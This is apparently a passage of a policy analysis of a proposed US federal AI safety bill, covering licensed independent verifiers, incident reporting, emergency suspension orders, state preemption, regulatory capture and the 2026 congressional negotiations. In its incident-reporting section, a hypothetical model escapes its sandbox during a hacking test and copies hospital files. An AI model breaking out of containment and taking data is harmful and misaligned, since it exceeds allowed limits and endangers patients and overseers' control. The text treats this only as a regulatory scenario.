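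To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it will assess developers. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete or if it fails to identify inadequate safeguards in a model it verified. Marlow must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Marlow and the under secretary at the same time, so Marlow cannot soften the findings first. Marlow then has 14 days to set out its corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether they are adequate.

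An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that Marlow's model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 5% the expected loss is $250 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 5%, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The under secretary's rules would need to give IVOs something easier to measure, such as whether a model can escape from a specified sandbox.

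The act also shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would risk verifying a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the shield removes one of their reasons to be careful, and the threat of losing their licence would have to replace it.

The under secretary would have no subpoena power. After an incident at a very large developer, the under secretary could order a new assessment and see the IVO's unredacted report and supporting material. The government would be investigating partly through a firm that the developer had hired. A smaller developer would have no IVO, so the under secretary would depend mostly on what the developer chose to put in its incident report.

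### Incident reports and emergency orders

During a hacking test, one of Marlow's models leaves its sandbox and copies files from a hospital. The act requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would probably have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's threshold. But the act does not define loss of control, and Marlow could argue that it had kept control because its staff could still switch the model off. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that an escape from a sandbox counts as loss of control.

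If Marlow's staff conclude at 9am on Monday that the model escaped, they have 72 hours, until 9am on Thursday, to tell the under secretary. If the break-in puts patients at imminent risk of death or serious injury, Marlow must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72 hours start only once the company knows enough to believe that an incident has happened, and the act does not require it to search for incidents. Anthropic would not have had to report its January break-in until after it found the overlooked transcripts in August.

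Suppose that the IVO then decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the dates run as follows:

1. Marlow has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April.
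3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began.
4. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order by then, with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

Defying an order could cost Marlow $10 million a day, which is about 9% of OpenAI's daily revenue. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

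Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to the homeland security secretary. If Congress wants both bills, it will have to decide which official has the power to restrict a model.

The new system would take time to build. If the act became law in March 2027, rules for IVOs would be due that September. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first suitable licence was issued. If the under secretary issued that licence at the end of 2027, the deadline would be the end of 2028.

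### State laws

The act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the federal ones, but a judge might give more weight to the sponsors' stated aim.

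States would keep their general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and their laws protecting children. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. State attorneys general could also request developers' federal reports and sue for federal penalties, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

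### The objection that rules protect large companies

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has warned that hasty AI regulation would entrench the largest technology companies. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. Large developers might even welcome such a rule, which is one reason to be wary when they propose one.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and analytics. Shortly after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these companies. They tended to drop the smaller ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated. But most of the GDPR applies to companies of every size.

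Obernolte and Trahan rely on their thresholds to avoid this effect. Obernolte's office argues that tying the duties to substantial spending on AI lets smaller companies concentrate on building new technology. The arithmetic mostly supports this. A company that only just qualifies as large has spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, so if the yearly audit and paperwork cost $5 million, they would take 1.5% of that spending. A company that only just qualifies as very large has spent about $3.3 billion a year, so $50 million for an IVO would also be 1.5%.

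The objection is therefore weak against the FRONTIER Act. It is much stronger against a licence or charter, because a start-up waiting a year for permission must pay its staff and investors while established companies keep selling. Amodei's waiting period could also help the leading developers if it slowed a competitor trying to catch up, although it would slow Anthropic too.

### The risk of regulatory capture

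A regulator needs experts, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes IVOs will attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies. These engineers would know where to look for problems, but some might hold shares in their old employers or hope to return to them.

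The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's expertise. Boeing's own employees certified parts of the plane for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

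IVO staff would be more independent than Boeing's certifiers because they would not be the developer's employees. But the act lets a developer choose and pay its IVO, and an IVO that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. One of the best tests of this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared factories that hired their own auditors with factories that had randomly assigned ones. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

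Congress could copy this by having the under secretary assign IVOs at random and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. The act already lets the under secretary order a second assessment to check the first, and it requires GAO to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. But random assignment requires several qualified firms, and at first there may be only one or two.

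The objection that an agency could be captured applies to every design, because any agency that regulates a complicated industry runs that risk. The risk is greatest where the developer chooses and pays the people who check it. It is lower with NSA reviewers on government salaries, although they could later take jobs with developers.

### Pay and hiring

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The government also has a capacity problem, since ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000 a year and frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much.

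For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. In 2023, Britain had put an initial £100 million, more than ten times as much, into what became its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above most civil service pay, and hired Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, to lead its research. AISI's experience suggests that a government can attract good people for less than a developer would pay if it gives them interesting work and access to the models.

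The June draft dealt with this problem better than the FRONTIER Act does. It would have let CAISI pay critical experts more than the ordinary scale allows. The $100 million a year it authorised would have covered 150 employees at an average cost of $300,000 each, leaving $55 million for computing and contractors, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. The FRONTIER Act includes no appropriation and doesn't allow higher pay. It lets the under secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

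A shortage of experts would weaken any design, but it would weaken the Gottheimer–Lawler bill most, because reviewers who ran out of time would have to allow a model's release. The FRONTIER Act moves much of the technical work to IVOs, but the under secretary would still need enough specialists to judge which IVOs were competent. Embedded evaluators could be the hardest to recruit, since every company would need its own team.

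### Presidential control and *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without accusing her of wrongdoing. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court ended this kind of protection for the leaders of agencies like the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

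The ruling makes it much harder to create the independent agency that El-Sayed wants. Congress can give such an agency fixed duties and its own income, and a president would need a new law to abolish it. But the president could dismiss its leaders over a decision he disliked. The Court indicated in 2025 that the Federal Reserve might be a special case because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI agency could not claim.

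*Trump v. Slaughter* changes little for the FRONTIER Act, because the act's under secretary would not have been independent anyway. The commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation and make the final decision on emergency orders.

A president could misuse this control by having the secretary suspend a model from a developer he disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why developers might fear this. The act would require the secretary to give reasons and, if the developer asked, hold a hearing, but a court could not review a provisional order in its first 45 days unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The president could also protect a developer he favoured, because the act would not require the secretary to issue an order, however alarming the IVO's referral.

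Congress can limit both dangers without making an agency independent. It could let a judge review a provisional order within days, and it could require the secretary to publish a reason for rejecting a referral. The FRONTIER Act already requires the secretary to send Congress every emergency order within three days. State attorneys general could also enforce the reporting and audit duties if the Justice Department would not. But the department could block a state by bringing its own case and then settling it for a small sum.

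Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, this objection applies to almost any federal regulator. The FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, is now as exposed to presidential control as a new agency would be. Opponents of a new agency therefore can't use the ruling to argue for leaving AI to the FTC. The ruling does support leaving some enforcement to the states, because the president cannot fire state attorneys general.

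### Overlap with existing regulators

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation that urged Congress to rely on existing regulators with expertise in particular fields rather than create a new federal body to make rules for AI. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, reports that the framework also calls for federal law to override some state laws, and that the White House wanted Congress to act by the end of the year.

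Existing regulators understand their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, knows more about medical devices than an AI agency would, and a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool should not have to satisfy two regulators with different tests. This is a strong objection to Jayapal's plan, which would regulate union recognition, ownership and competition as well as safety. Labour and antitrust agencies already do much of that work.

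The argument for relying on existing regulators has less force against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The FDA can judge a diagnostic tool, but no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes during a test. CAISI would need the developer's consent to examine the model, and the FTC would have to show deception or unfairness before it could act.

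The FRONTIER Act falls between the two positions. It would create a new office with power to make rules, which the White House opposes, but would put it inside an existing department, the Commerce Department. Part of that department's job is to promote American business, which would give it a conflict of interest that a separate agency might avoid.

### The negotiations in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, when it went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. By early December there was no sign of a committee vote, and the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

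The sponsors disagree about state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a "federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. The revised bill would probably let California put an independent organisation inside each developer, which Governor Newsom's advisers were considering, but the July version probably would not.

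The revised bill would also require developers to disclose more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and to have that work audited. Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the new text by late November.

The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would not create a single standard, because each state could still add requirements. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but opposes broad limits on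 the states. He objected even to the June draft's three-year displacement of state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

Trade unions and some safety groups attacked the June draft because it would preempt some state laws. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called any attempt to tie states' hands unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The narrower July version won over some doubters. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

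Ted Lieu has more influence than most of these critics. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. In June, he and the other leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). He is now writing his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another rival plan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

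The Associated Press reported on 4 December that legislators had no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House framework, though he doubted the result would satisfy their voters.

In January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but with 56 senators they will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. The July version offers Republicans a single national rule, which they want, in return for compulsory audits and emergency powers. Trahan's revision keeps the duties but withdraws much of that offer, so it will probably be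 easier to pass in the House but harder to enact.
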